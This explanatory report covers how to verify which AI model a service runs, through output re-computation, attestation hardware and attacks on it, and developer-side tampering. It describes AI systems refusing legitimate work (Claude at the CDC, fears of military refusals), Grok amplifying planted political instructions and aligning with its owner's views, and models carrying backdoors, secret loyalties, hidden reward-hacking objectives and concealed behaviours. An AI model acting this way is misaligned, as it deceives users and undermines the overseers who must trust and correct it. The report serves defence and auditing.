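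| Change by the provider | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit storage of intermediate results | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The 4-bit copy is therefore easy to detect with 300 tokens, a few paragraphs of text. If the verifier can flag at most 1 per cent of honest batches, the corresponding figure falls to 0.977 at 300 tokens and reaches 1.000 at 1,000 tokens. The researchers drew each batch at random from many answers, so a single 300-token answer might give a less reliable result.

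It can also be hard to decide which noise is harmless, as the tests of Qwen3-30B showed. The model sends each token through only some parts of its network, and other customers' text in the same group of requests can affect which parts it uses. When the researchers ran the unaltered model with a different program, a widely used one from Hugging Face, its average score was 0.06, slightly worse than the 4-bit copy's 0.05. They left these runs out of the main results for this model, reasoning that a customer might reasonably object to such a large difference. That choice is defensible, but it means the table's results for this model depend on the provider and the verifier using the same kind of software. A service that promises verifiable answers would have to name its software as well as its model.

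### Using DiFR in practice

The verifier needs the model's weights, so customers can use DiFR to check hosts of open-weight models, but not developers that keep their weights private. Those developers can still use it internally. Anthropic might have found its bug sooner with a check of this kind, because the output of a service that never picks the most likely token would constantly differ from the reference.

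Hosts also have to let the customer set the seed and disclose exactly how they pick tokens. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that all hosts adopt one standard procedure. The method works with unmodified vLLM, a popular program for running open models. The team did not test it with speculative decoding, a common speedup in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them.

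A customer can check a host without its cooperation by asking for answers at temperature zero, where the seed makes no difference. In November 2025 the researchers did this with five companies that hosted Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision model, and Silicon Flow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older template with a different system prompt (the hidden instructions that precede a conversation), which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest host could pass this check by running the real model only for requests at temperature zero, which few ordinary users make.

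The shared seed also makes DiFR harder to fool than simpler tests, some of which measure only how surprising the answers are on average. The researchers defeated one of these by adjusting the temperature of a 4-bit copy until its average matched the real model's. The test then did little better than guessing. DiFR still detected the copy, because changing the temperature doesn't make a copy choose the same words as the original.

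For more sensitive checks, the team proposes that the provider send a compressed sample of the model's internal activity with each answer. This reveals a 4-bit copy after two tokens. To fake the sample, the provider would have to run the real model as well, which would cancel the savings from using the copy. The sample shows that the real model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text, because a provider could produce the text another way and then run the real model over it.

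### Zero-knowledge proofs of an answer

A zero-knowledge proof could provide much stronger evidence without the customer needing the weights. The provider would commit to its weights once, then prove that each answer came from those weights. With a private model, this would at least show that every customer gets the same model and that the provider hasn't replaced it since making the commitment.

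The obstacle is the amount of computing the provider has to do. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a Llama model with 7 billion weights. They also cite zkLLM, from 2024, which needed 986 seconds to make the commitment and 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Multiplying the zkLLM times by the 2,000 tokens of a long answer gives 23 days for the commitments and about 18 for the proofs, while a model usually writes that much text in a minute or so.

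That calculation is probably too pessimistic. The weights don't change between tokens, so the provider shouldn't have to commit to them 2,000 times. It could also prove a single pass over the finished answer, just as the DiFR verifier runs only one. The newer estimates for *zkLLMPoT*, which put proving a model's test score at about two minutes at most, suggest that proving an answer would take minutes rather than weeks. That is still far too slow for a chatbot, but it might be acceptable for a few disputed answers.

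| | DiFR | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the extra work | The verifier | The provider |
| Extra work per answer | One pass through the model | Minutes or more |
| Largest model in the tests cited here | 30 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
| Does the verifier need the weights? | Yes | No |
| Kind of evidence | Statistical, stronger with more tokens | Near certainty for each proven answer |

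A third option is for the provider to run its service on special hardware with a secure chip that signs a statement of which software it has loaded.

### Sixty random checks

Customers can check a random sample of answers instead of every one. The formula is the same as for re-running random segments of a training run, with substituted answers in place of faked segments. If a substitute model writes 5 per cent of the answers and the customer checks 60 at random, the probability of finding at least one substituted answer is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent. That probability is essentially the same whether a company receives ten thousand answers a day or ten million. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that running a model costs a few dollars per million tokens. At that rate, recomputing 60 answers of 500 tokens each would cost about ten cents.

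The formula assumes that the test detects every substituted answer. If it detects only half of them, the probability for 60 checks falls to 78 per cent. A test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine answers also has a 45 per cent chance of flagging at least one of 60 genuine answers, so a single flag doesn't prove substitution.

*API-TAIL* gives an idea of how far real tests fall short of perfect recognition. With 5 per cent substitution and 200 requests, a test that recognised every substitute answer would detect the substitution more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Across 16 combinations of model, settings and substitute, the paper's method succeeded between 0 and 96 per cent of the time. It did best when the substitute came from a different developer. When the provider replaced a Qwen model with the previous version of the same size, the method's success rate was 0 at 5 per cent substitution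 and only 7 per cent when a quarter of the answers were substitutes. A check with a shared seed should recognise individual answers more reliably, since it can detect even a quantized copy of the same model within a few hundred tokens.

Random checks work well against a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model to save money. Using that model for 5 per cent of answers saves at most 5 per cent of the computing cost, so the provider has to use it for many answers to make the substitution worthwhile. The more often it does so, the sooner a customer will notice. The prospect of losing customers may deter it.

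Random checks are a poor defence against an attacker who wants to change one particular answer. If one answer in a million is false, a customer needs about 3 million random checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. An attacker can also limit the change to a single customer or subject, so that checks by other customers or on other subjects will never find it. A customer who has kept the prompt, the seed and the answer can recompute the answer later, but first needs a reason to suspect it. Recomputing also won't reveal a backdoor in the model, because the verifier's copy contains the same backdoor and will produce the same words.

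## Hardware attestation: proving what software and model a machine loaded

Hardware attestation lets a customer's program check which software a server started before sending it any data. The check therefore covers every request, whereas sampling the service's answers reveals little about the rest. Attestation requires a secure processor, which can run a program in encrypted memory that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. This protected area is called an enclave or a trusted execution environment. The processor uses a private key to sign a statement of what the enclave started with, and the customer's program verifies that statement.

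The best-known service of this kind is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Tinfoil, a much smaller company, is easier to study because it runs open-weight models, which anyone can download to repeat its calculations. *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (Tinfoil, 2026) explains how the company ties a model's weights to the processor's signed statement.

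### Following a request

Tinfoil lists the hashes of the system software and the model in a configuration file in a public code repository. An automated job then calculates the measurements, or hashes, that a processor should report if it starts exactly this software, and signs them through Sigstore, which records them in its transparency log. Outsiders can rebuild the system image from its published components and get an identical file.

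Tinfoil's documentation describes what happens next.

1. When the server starts, the processor hashes the firmware (the first code to run) and the core of the operating system, including its start-up instructions. Those instructions contain the hash of the configuration file.
2. The start-up program checks that the configuration file on disk has that hash.
3. It asks each Nvidia GPU for a signed statement that the GPU is in its protected mode. If this check fails, the server doesn't start.
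4. The enclave creates a key pair for encrypted connections and keeps the private key in its own memory. The processor signs a report that ties the public key to the measurements.
5. The customer's program fetches the report and checks that the signing key belongs to a genuine AMD processor, using an AMD certificate built into the program.
6. It fetches the expected measurements, checks their signature and compares them with the report.
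7. It opens a connection and checks that the server is using the public key from the report. Only then does it send the prompt.

The last check stops an operator from showing customers a genuine report from one machine while answering from another. The second machine can't complete the connection without the enclave's private key.

In practice, the customer's program checks a router, which runs in its own enclave. The router checks the machine that runs the model in much the same way, then forwards the prompt to it.

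### Where the weights enter the measurement

The processor hashes what the machine needs to start. The model's weights load from disk later, so that hash doesn't cover them. A service that measured nothing else could give customers a valid attestation report while running any model.

Tinfoil closes this gap with a program called Modelwrap. It downloads a specific version of a model from Hugging Face, checks the files against the hub's hashes and packs them into a read-only disk image. It then divides the image into 4-kilobyte blocks and builds a tree of hashes over them, with 128 branches at each node. The package for Kimi K2 is 554 gigabytes, which makes about 135 million blocks but only four levels of hashes. The single hash at the top goes into the configuration file.

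The configuration file contains the top hash of a hash tree built from the weights, and the processor signs a measurement that depends on the file's hash. When the server loads the model, a Linux component called dm-verity hashes each block it reads and follows the tree to the top. If the result doesn't match the top hash, the server gets an error instead of the data. Android phones have used the same mechanism since 2013 to detect changes to their system files. Because the check happens during the read, nobody can swap the file between verification and loading.

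Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, nothing compares them with the top hash until the server loads them from disk again.

Customers can verify an open-weight model by running Modelwrap on the same Hugging Face version and comparing the top hash. With a private model, they can confirm only that the service is still using the same file. The model's owner can encrypt the disk and release the key only to an enclave that passes attestation, so Tinfoil never sees the weights.

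The router has a fixed list of which code repository belongs to which model, but it accepts the latest release in each repository. Tinfoil could therefore publish a release with different weights, and the router would accept it without any change to its own measurement. The new release would appear in the public log, and the router also lists the release and expected measurement for every model it serves. A customer who wants to be sure of getting the same weights has to save those values and watch for changes.

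### What it costs

Tinfoil measured the overhead of checking the weights on three models. The tree of hashes adds about 0.8 per cent to the storage, because every 128 blocks of data need one more block for their hashes. Each model has to be packaged only once, which took 5 seconds for a 549-megabyte model and 13 minutes 25 seconds for Kimi K2.

Loading a model from a fast disk takes about 80 per cent longer with dm-verity's checks, so a five-minute start becomes nine minutes. Tinfoil expects a newer version of Linux to speed up these reads by roughly 35 per cent. Once the model has loaded, dm-verity does not affect the speed of answers.

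The GPU's protected mode also adds overhead for as long as the service runs. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Tan and others that put this overhead at about 20 per cent on Nvidia's H100. At that rate, a host that needed ten GPUs for its traffic would need about twelve. The H100 dates from 2022, and the figure may differ for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The overhead also depends on the workload, since much of it comes from encrypting data that moves between the main processor and the GPU.

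Attestation also restricts the choice of hardware. According to Guo and colleagues, only certain Nvidia chips support the protected mode, and companies that run models on Google's, Amazon's or Huawei's AI chips would have to redesign their systems. They propose auditing randomly chosen answers instead, which slows a service by about 1 per cent and needs no special chips. The audit assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on at least a tenth of requests, whereas attestation applies to every request.

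### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on servers with its own chips. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise that users' devices will send data only to servers that prove they are running publicly listed software. *OpenPcc* (2026), a proposal for a similar system on ordinary hardware, objects that the operator and the root of trust "are essentially the same party". Apple designs the chip that signs the attestation report, writes the software the report describes, and runs the service. If Apple were dishonest, it could build chips that sign false reports.

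Apple has partly addressed this objection in its newer servers. In June 2026 it extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that wherever a compromised component could leak users' data, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent companies. Apple also keeps an append-only list of all the Google machines in the service. InfoQ (2026) describes the rollout as a preview that was still expanding over the summer, with Apple's own servers running in parallel.

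Apple still decides which software its devices trust. It promises to publish all the programs for inspection, but its models are private, so outsiders can't examine the weights that a hash identifies. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues had to reverse-engineer the software on Apple's devices before they could send the model their own questions and measure its performance (*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, 2026).

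### Attacks by someone who can open the server

Attestation is supposed to protect customers from the server's operator, who usually has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses this access. They built an interposer, a small device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the parts cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

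The processor encrypts this traffic, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An observer can recognise repeated values and use the patterns to work out secrets. The researchers extracted secret keys from enclaves on both Intel and AMD processors. On some fully updated Intel machines, these included the key that signs attestation reports. Anyone with that key can sign a report for software that no enclave ran, and a customer's program will accept the report.

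The attack also defeated Nvidia's attestation, although the researchers didn't extract a key from the GPU. They told SecurityWeek that Nvidia's system relies on a protected virtual machine on the main processor. With the processor's key, they could pass the GPU check while running AI software without protection. A second root of trust therefore adds security only if it doesn't depend on the first.

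Two similar attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared a few weeks earlier. The Battering RAM device costs about $50, but both attacks work only on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on DDR5, which the latest servers use.

Intel and AMD published advisories about TEE.fail, but SC Media reports that neither company intends to issue a fix. Both regard physical attacks on memory as outside the protection they promise for their products. That limit is reasonable for a company that runs attested software in its own building, but much less reassuring for a customer who wants attestation because the server is in someone else's building.

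The attack requires someone to open a machine and install a device, so a purely remote intruder, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face, couldn't use it. But if the customer's program accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker could buy a server, extract its key and use the key to sign reports for a different, unprotected machine that serves the customer. Tinfoil's customers check an AMD processor, whose attestation key the researchers did not recover, but Tinfoil's router also accepts Intel machines. Apple's list of approved hardware should make this harder, because the attacker would need the key of a listed machine.

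### Weights that change in memory

The weights can also change after they are loaded into memory. Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge, and reading one row of memory cells rapidly and repeatedly can drain charge from neighboring rows until some bits flip. This technique, called Rowhammer, has been known on ordinary processors for over a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to demonstrate it on a separate graphics card, Nvidia's RTX A6000.

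Flipping one bit can greatly change a model's output because of how computers store weights. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent (the power of two that scales the number) and ten for the digits. Flipping the first exponent bit of a weight of 0.4137 multiplies it by 65,536, to about 27,100, which makes the other weights' contributions negligible.

The researchers lowered the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56 to 80 percentage points with a single flip of this kind. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system*. Damage this severe is easy to notice, since almost every answer is wrong. Planting a backdoor is harder because the attacker must flip particular bits, though Lin and colleagues cite earlier research that planted backdoors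 this way.

The attacker must be able to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, which can happen when a cloud company divides a GPU's time between customers. The attack also relied on the owner having switched off error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so the memory can repair errors. ECC corrects one flipped bit in each group of 16 bytes and detects two, but three flips can make it miscorrect the data. Nvidia confirmed the problem and recommends switching ECC on, which uses some memory and can slow the card.

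In 2026, three further attacks, GPUBreach, GeForge and GDDRHammer, used flipped bits to take control of the whole computer, but ECC still stopped them. ECC didn't stop a fourth attack, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which spends much more of the available time on the rows next to the target and less on the decoy rows that distract the memory's built-in defences. The table compares the number of flips on the same model of card without ECC.

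| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000 |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

With so many flips, some fall close enough together to defeat ECC. Tests on four types of card produced roughly 190,000 flips, including 387 cases where two flips fell in the same 16 bytes and two cases where three did. When the researchers switched ECC on, an A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error disables the card until somebody resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes in the cloud. The researchers also took control of a computer with ECC on, partly because the card keeps working for about 10 milliseconds after it detects an uncorrectable error.

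They told Nvidia in April 2026, and Nvidia asked them to wait until August 25, when it planned to publish a security notice. ECC is still worth having, since it repairs the single-bit flips that ruined the image classifiers and most of the flips that GPUThor causes. But if a system is unprotected, an attacker who controls the computer can replace the whole model instead of altering individual weights.

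All these flips occurred in GDDR6, the memory in workstation cards. Large data-centre chips such as the H100 use HBM instead, so the results don't show that the same attacks work there. A service can also keep strangers' programs off its GPUs so that they can't hammer the memory. To catch faults from any cause, it could hash the weights in GPU memory from time to time. At the GPU hashing speed that Spoczynski and Melara report, hashing a 16-gigabyte model would take less than a fiftieth of a second.

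### HAMLOCK: half of the backdoor in the chip

Attestation assumes that a chip carries out its instructions correctly. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) describe a backdoor that breaks this assumption, with one part in the model and the other in the chip that runs it. They tested it on image classifiers.

The attacker alters one to three neurons so that they produce unusually high values when a picture contains the trigger, a small square. This has almost no effect on the model's answer. The attacker also adds two tiny circuits to the chip. The first reads only a few bits of the altered neurons' values and, when the values are high enough, activates the second, which raises the score of the attacker's chosen answer. For example, a model might give a stop sign a score of 9 for "stop" and 2 for "speed limit". If the circuit adds 11 to the second score, "speed limit" wins by 13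 to 9.

On the altered chip, the one-neuron version produced the attacker's answer for every triggered picture, and the three-neuron version did so for 93 to 100 per cent. On an ordinary chip, at most 0.6 per cent of triggered pictures got the attacker's answer. Accuracy on normal pictures fell by less than 3 points.

Two of the scanners that the BadBone team used, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, found nothing in any of the altered models. Neural Cleanse couldn't detect the trigger because it causes wrong answers only on the altered chip. The circuits are also hard to find, since they take up at most about 0.1 per cent of the chip's area. They increased power use by up to 3.4 per cent in one design and by less than 0.05 per cent in the others. Amgain and colleagues argue that such differences can't be distinguished from normal manufacturing variation, though they didn't test methods for inspecting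 chips.

The attacker has to control the chip's design or manufacture and know how the chip will run the model. The paper considers custom chips for devices such as cars and cameras, not commercial GPUs, so it isn't evidence of a backdoor in the hardware that Tinfoil or Apple uses. Swarup Bhunia, a co-author, told Help Net Security (*A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*) that he expects the method to also work for language models on custom chips, which his team is now studying.

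Bhunia recommends inspecting finished chips and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs. Monitoring would need better tools than the two detectors tried in the paper, which examine only inputs and outputs. Both did little better than guessing when tested on the complete system with the altered chip active.

The divided design has a weakness that the paper doesn't test. An ordinary backdoor gives the same wrong answer on any computer, but this one needs the altered chip. If a car maker saved some of the pictures its cars had processed and ran them through the same model on a different company's chip, any triggered picture would probably get a different answer. The check would work only if the sample included a triggered picture, and the attacker can make those very rare by having the circuits activate only when several conditions are met at once, or only after the chip has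 processed a certain number of pictures. Someone with the original weights could also find the altered neurons by comparison, unless the manufacturer made the change while loading the model onto the chip, where the customer can't read the weights back.

### An accurate report about a harmful model

Attestation proves which file a machine loaded but provides no evidence that the file is harmless, so a backdoored model can pass attestation on sound hardware. For example, a volunteer could fine-tune an open model, make a Lazarus-style edit to a few neurons and upload the result to Hugging Face. If a service then packages this model with Modelwrap, the files will match the hub's hashes, every block will pass the check during loading, and the processor will sign an accurate report.

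A customer can rule out changes made after the developer's release by combining attestation with a signed manifest. The customer checks the developer's signature on a downloaded copy, runs Modelwrap on that copy and compares the top hash with the one in the service's configuration file. If the hashes match, the model on the server is the one the developer signed. This check would not detect a fault from poisoned training data, because the fault would be in both copies.

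If somebody later discovers such a fault, the public log shows which releases contained the faulty weights and when the service published them. A customer who saved the attestation reports can then work out which answers came from the faulty model.

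## Changes made by the developer: Grok's system prompt and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Signatures, training records and attestation help users confirm they are getting what the developer released. They don't protect users when the developer, or one of its employees, makes a harmful change, because the altered version will also have a valid signature. How fast such a change reaches users depends on who runs the model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs its chatbot Grok itself and can change every user's answers within minutes. The US military uses copies of Anthropic's Claude on separate systems, and a dispute over what Anthropic could do to them reached two courts in 2026.

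### Grok's unauthorised instructions

Editing a system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour without altering its weights, so a signature that covers only the weights stays valid. On May 14, 2025, people who tagged Grok on the social network X under posts about baseball or television got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. Some replies included the claim that Grok's creators had told it to treat the genocide as real, though a chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence.

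xAI explained the next day that somebody had made an unauthorised modification to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Whoever made it had got round the company's review of prompt changes, and xAI didn't name the person. It was the second such case in three months. In February users had found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had added it without asking.

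xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to prevent employees from changing a prompt without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. In early July it added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line but gave another cause. An update to separate code had brought back old instructions, including one not to fear offending people who are politically correct, and they stayed active for 16 hours.

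Publication did let outsiders read the new line and question it. It also helped with a subtler problem that month. When the programmer Simon Willison asked the new Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's opinions before answering. The system prompt contained no instruction to do this. xAI said the model had inferred that it should align its answer with the company's views, and the company changed the prompt. In November 2025 Grok rated Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, which Musk blamed on manipulative questions from users.

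xAI did not attribute any of these later episodes to an unauthorised edit, so its stricter review may have worked against rogue employees. Review doesn't help when the company itself approves a bad instruction or overlooks old code. Users also can't confirm that the prompt on GitHub is everything Grok receives, which would take something like hardware attestation covering the prompt as well as the software.

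### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

Six days after the Hitler posts, the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced contracts of up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The most detailed public account of the department's later dispute with Anthropic is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on August 27.

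The Department had been using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. That autumn it told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. By then the military relied on the company. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive described Claude as extensively deployed for intelligence analysis and other critical work, and argued that current models were not reliable enough for some uses.

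On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and on March 3 he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws.

### What could Anthropic change?

Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought its limits had been crossed. He also warned that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic added new data, and that the Department would be relying on a black box that could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

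Anthropic replied that it hands over a finished model and then has no access to it. The installed weights don't change, and Anthropic can't alter them, switch the model off or see what the military asks it. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Department and its cloud providers test before approving it. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company also told an appeals court it had no "kill switch". Claude Gov does include a program that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the program can't intervene.

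Michael was also concerned because, he said, Anthropic had wanted the Department to call it in real time for permission to make an exception to the limits, and an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in one operation. Anthropic had done nothing to stop that operation, and Amodei had told the Department that he had no objection to it. The government also pointed to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had refused some legitimate prompts. Judge Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

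The government's argument changed during the case. In a March 17 declaration, Michael still warned that Anthropic could shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updated models, and by the summer the government's lawyers called the threat "model poisoning". They conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model, but argued that the Department could no longer trust the company.

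### Two courts, two laws

Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond. She found that the designation did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, which requires a danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. A supplier that openly insists on contract terms doesn't fit that description. The Department had also failed to explain why milder measures would not work. Anthropic lost a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The judge also stressed that the Department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

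The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the other designation. It refused to suspend the designation in April, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported, and upheld it by two votes to one on September 25. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law behind this designation, passed in 2018, is broader. It covers "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating its design, even if the developer means well.

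According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no quarrel" with the California ruling because the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. They thought the Department reasonably feared that Anthropic might stop Claude from doing work the Department considered authorised and necessary. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes their concern about overly constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

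The majority's reading could apply to almost any AI supplier, since all major developers train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its October 13 petition for a rehearing, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the petition on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

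The latest reports, from November 20, show no decision on the petition. So at the start of December, the Department can apparently still remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. The California ruling against the other designation and the wider ban also stands, so other federal agencies may use Claude.

### Evidence that could have settled the facts

Two Anthropic executives described the company's access in sworn statements. Judge Lin accepted their account because the government offered no evidence against it. The published record describes no independent inspection. The lack of contrary evidence still gives the account some support, because the Department and its contractors control the systems and were well placed to find any connection that Anthropic could use.

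| Question | Useful evidence | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Can Anthropic change or stop an installed model? | Hashes of the weights, network rules, a list of accounts with access | A fairly complete answer |
| Will Claude refuse lawful work? | Tests on realistic military tasks | How often it refuses tasks of that kind |
| Is a new version poisoned? | Training records, inspection of the weights, tests | Less reason for suspicion, but no proof |

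The first question would have been easy to answer. A contractor could hash the installed weights every day and compare the result with the hash from the day of approval. A match would rule out secret edits and "drift". A hash can't show whether someone can switch the model off, so the contractor would also have to check who can log in and which outside computers the system contacts.

Tests could have answered much of the second question. The two courts describe Claude's limits differently. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could enforce the two disputed limits only through its contract, while the appeals court relied on Anthropic's statement that it builds restrictions into Claude. Both descriptions can be true, since training may make a model refuse some tasks that the contract permits. If Claude Gov completed 3,000 realistic tasks chosen at random without refusing any, the Department could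 be 95 per cent confident that it refuses fewer than one in 1,000 tasks of that kind.

The Department had a legitimate worry about new versions. Comparing hashes can't reveal tampering in a new model, because it differs from the old one throughout, and ordinary tests can miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. But models from xAI, Google and OpenAI carry the same risk. The Department could reduce it by keeping the approved version in service until the new one passed its tests, or by giving critical work to models from two suppliers.

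No test can show whether an openly declared restriction is manipulation. A limit written into the contract isn't secret, so if integrity means freedom from secret or unauthorised changes, the remaining disagreement is about who has the authority to set that limit.

### Secret loyalties

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain why a secret loyalty, a model's hidden allegiance to one person or group, could be more dangerous than ordinary corruption. People who seized power by force have needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom could refuse. If AI systems did enough of that work and were secretly loyal to one leader, that check would disappear. A loyal model that helped build its successors could also pass the loyalty on to them.

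Executives have the motive and opportunity to tamper with their own company's models. Banerjee and Aarne think the temptation would be greatest after a sudden technical advance gave one company far more capable AI than anyone else. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as examples of what happens when powerful people are not accountable. Volkswagen is the closest parallel. Its diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. The software came from Volkswagen itself, so a digital signature on it would have been valid. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road.

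Junior engineers are a threat for a different reason. They work directly with the weights and training data, and they attract less attention. Most post-training data comes from private sources, so poisoning it usually takes an insider. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers check this data less carefully than text from the web. They add that no court appears to have tested how American computer-crime law applies to an employee who subverts a model using access the company gave them. In future, an AI agent that helps train its successor could also be an insider.

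Experiments suggest that auditors can find some hidden dispositions if they have enough access. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model, failed. The hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the system that scored the model's answers, a simpler objective than loyalty to a person.

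Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) came closer in *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalties to particular countries. The models did not disclose these behaviours when asked directly. An AI agent that investigated them did best with tools that used other models to write many varied questions. It was less successful when the researchers had taught the behaviour through example conversations and then trained the model not to reveal it, and a determined insider would presumably do both.

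Checking the training data may not work either. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model used as a filter failed to remove the poisoned examples even though researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. They conclude more broadly that a company should also monitor and restrict a model in use, on the assumption that its earlier checks missed something.

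### Approval by several people and a record of changes

The May incident at xAI shows why review should not depend on employees choosing to follow the procedure. A company can enforce review with digital signatures. For example, it could give separate keys to five people in different departments and program its servers to load a system prompt or a set of weights only if two of the five have signed its hash. One employee acting alone could not meet that condition, but the company could still make changes when three of the five were away.

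A chief executive could pressure two subordinates into signing, so one of the required keys should belong to someone the executive can't dismiss, such as an outside auditor. Whoever administers the servers could also remove the signature check, so the company needs separate controls over the program that performs it. Attestation could confirm to customers that the servers are running that program.

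The company should record each approved change in a log, with the time, the hash of the new version and the names of those who approved it. If it links the entries by hash, as Git links commits, and publishes the latest hash every day, it can't rewrite the log without being detected. It can still keep its prompts private by adding a secret random number to each prompt before hashing it, and later disclose the prompt and the number to investigators.

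A log only records what happened, so two dishonest approvers could approve a harmful change and log it accurately. Outside inspectors could compare the log with the running system and test the model for hidden behaviour. The 2025 experiment suggests that the inspectors would need the weights and training data, which developers are reluctant to share. Some governments are starting to require outside audits by law.

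Inspectors also need a written standard to judge the model against. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for Claude. Under the constitution's 2026 version, Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Such a document can't prevent a secret loyalty, but it makes one a clear breach of a public promise. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Military buyers would therefore need their own specification, listing what the model will refuse and how often it refused in tests. Such a list would not have resolved the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the two limits, but it could have reduced the fear of unexpected refusals.

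### Making urgent changes

Developers object that they must be able to act fast. If a chatbot starts praising Hitler or giving instructions for making a weapon, waiting days for a committee would do more harm than a hasty correction. Attackers also keep finding new ways around a model's safety rules, and users are at risk until the developer responds.

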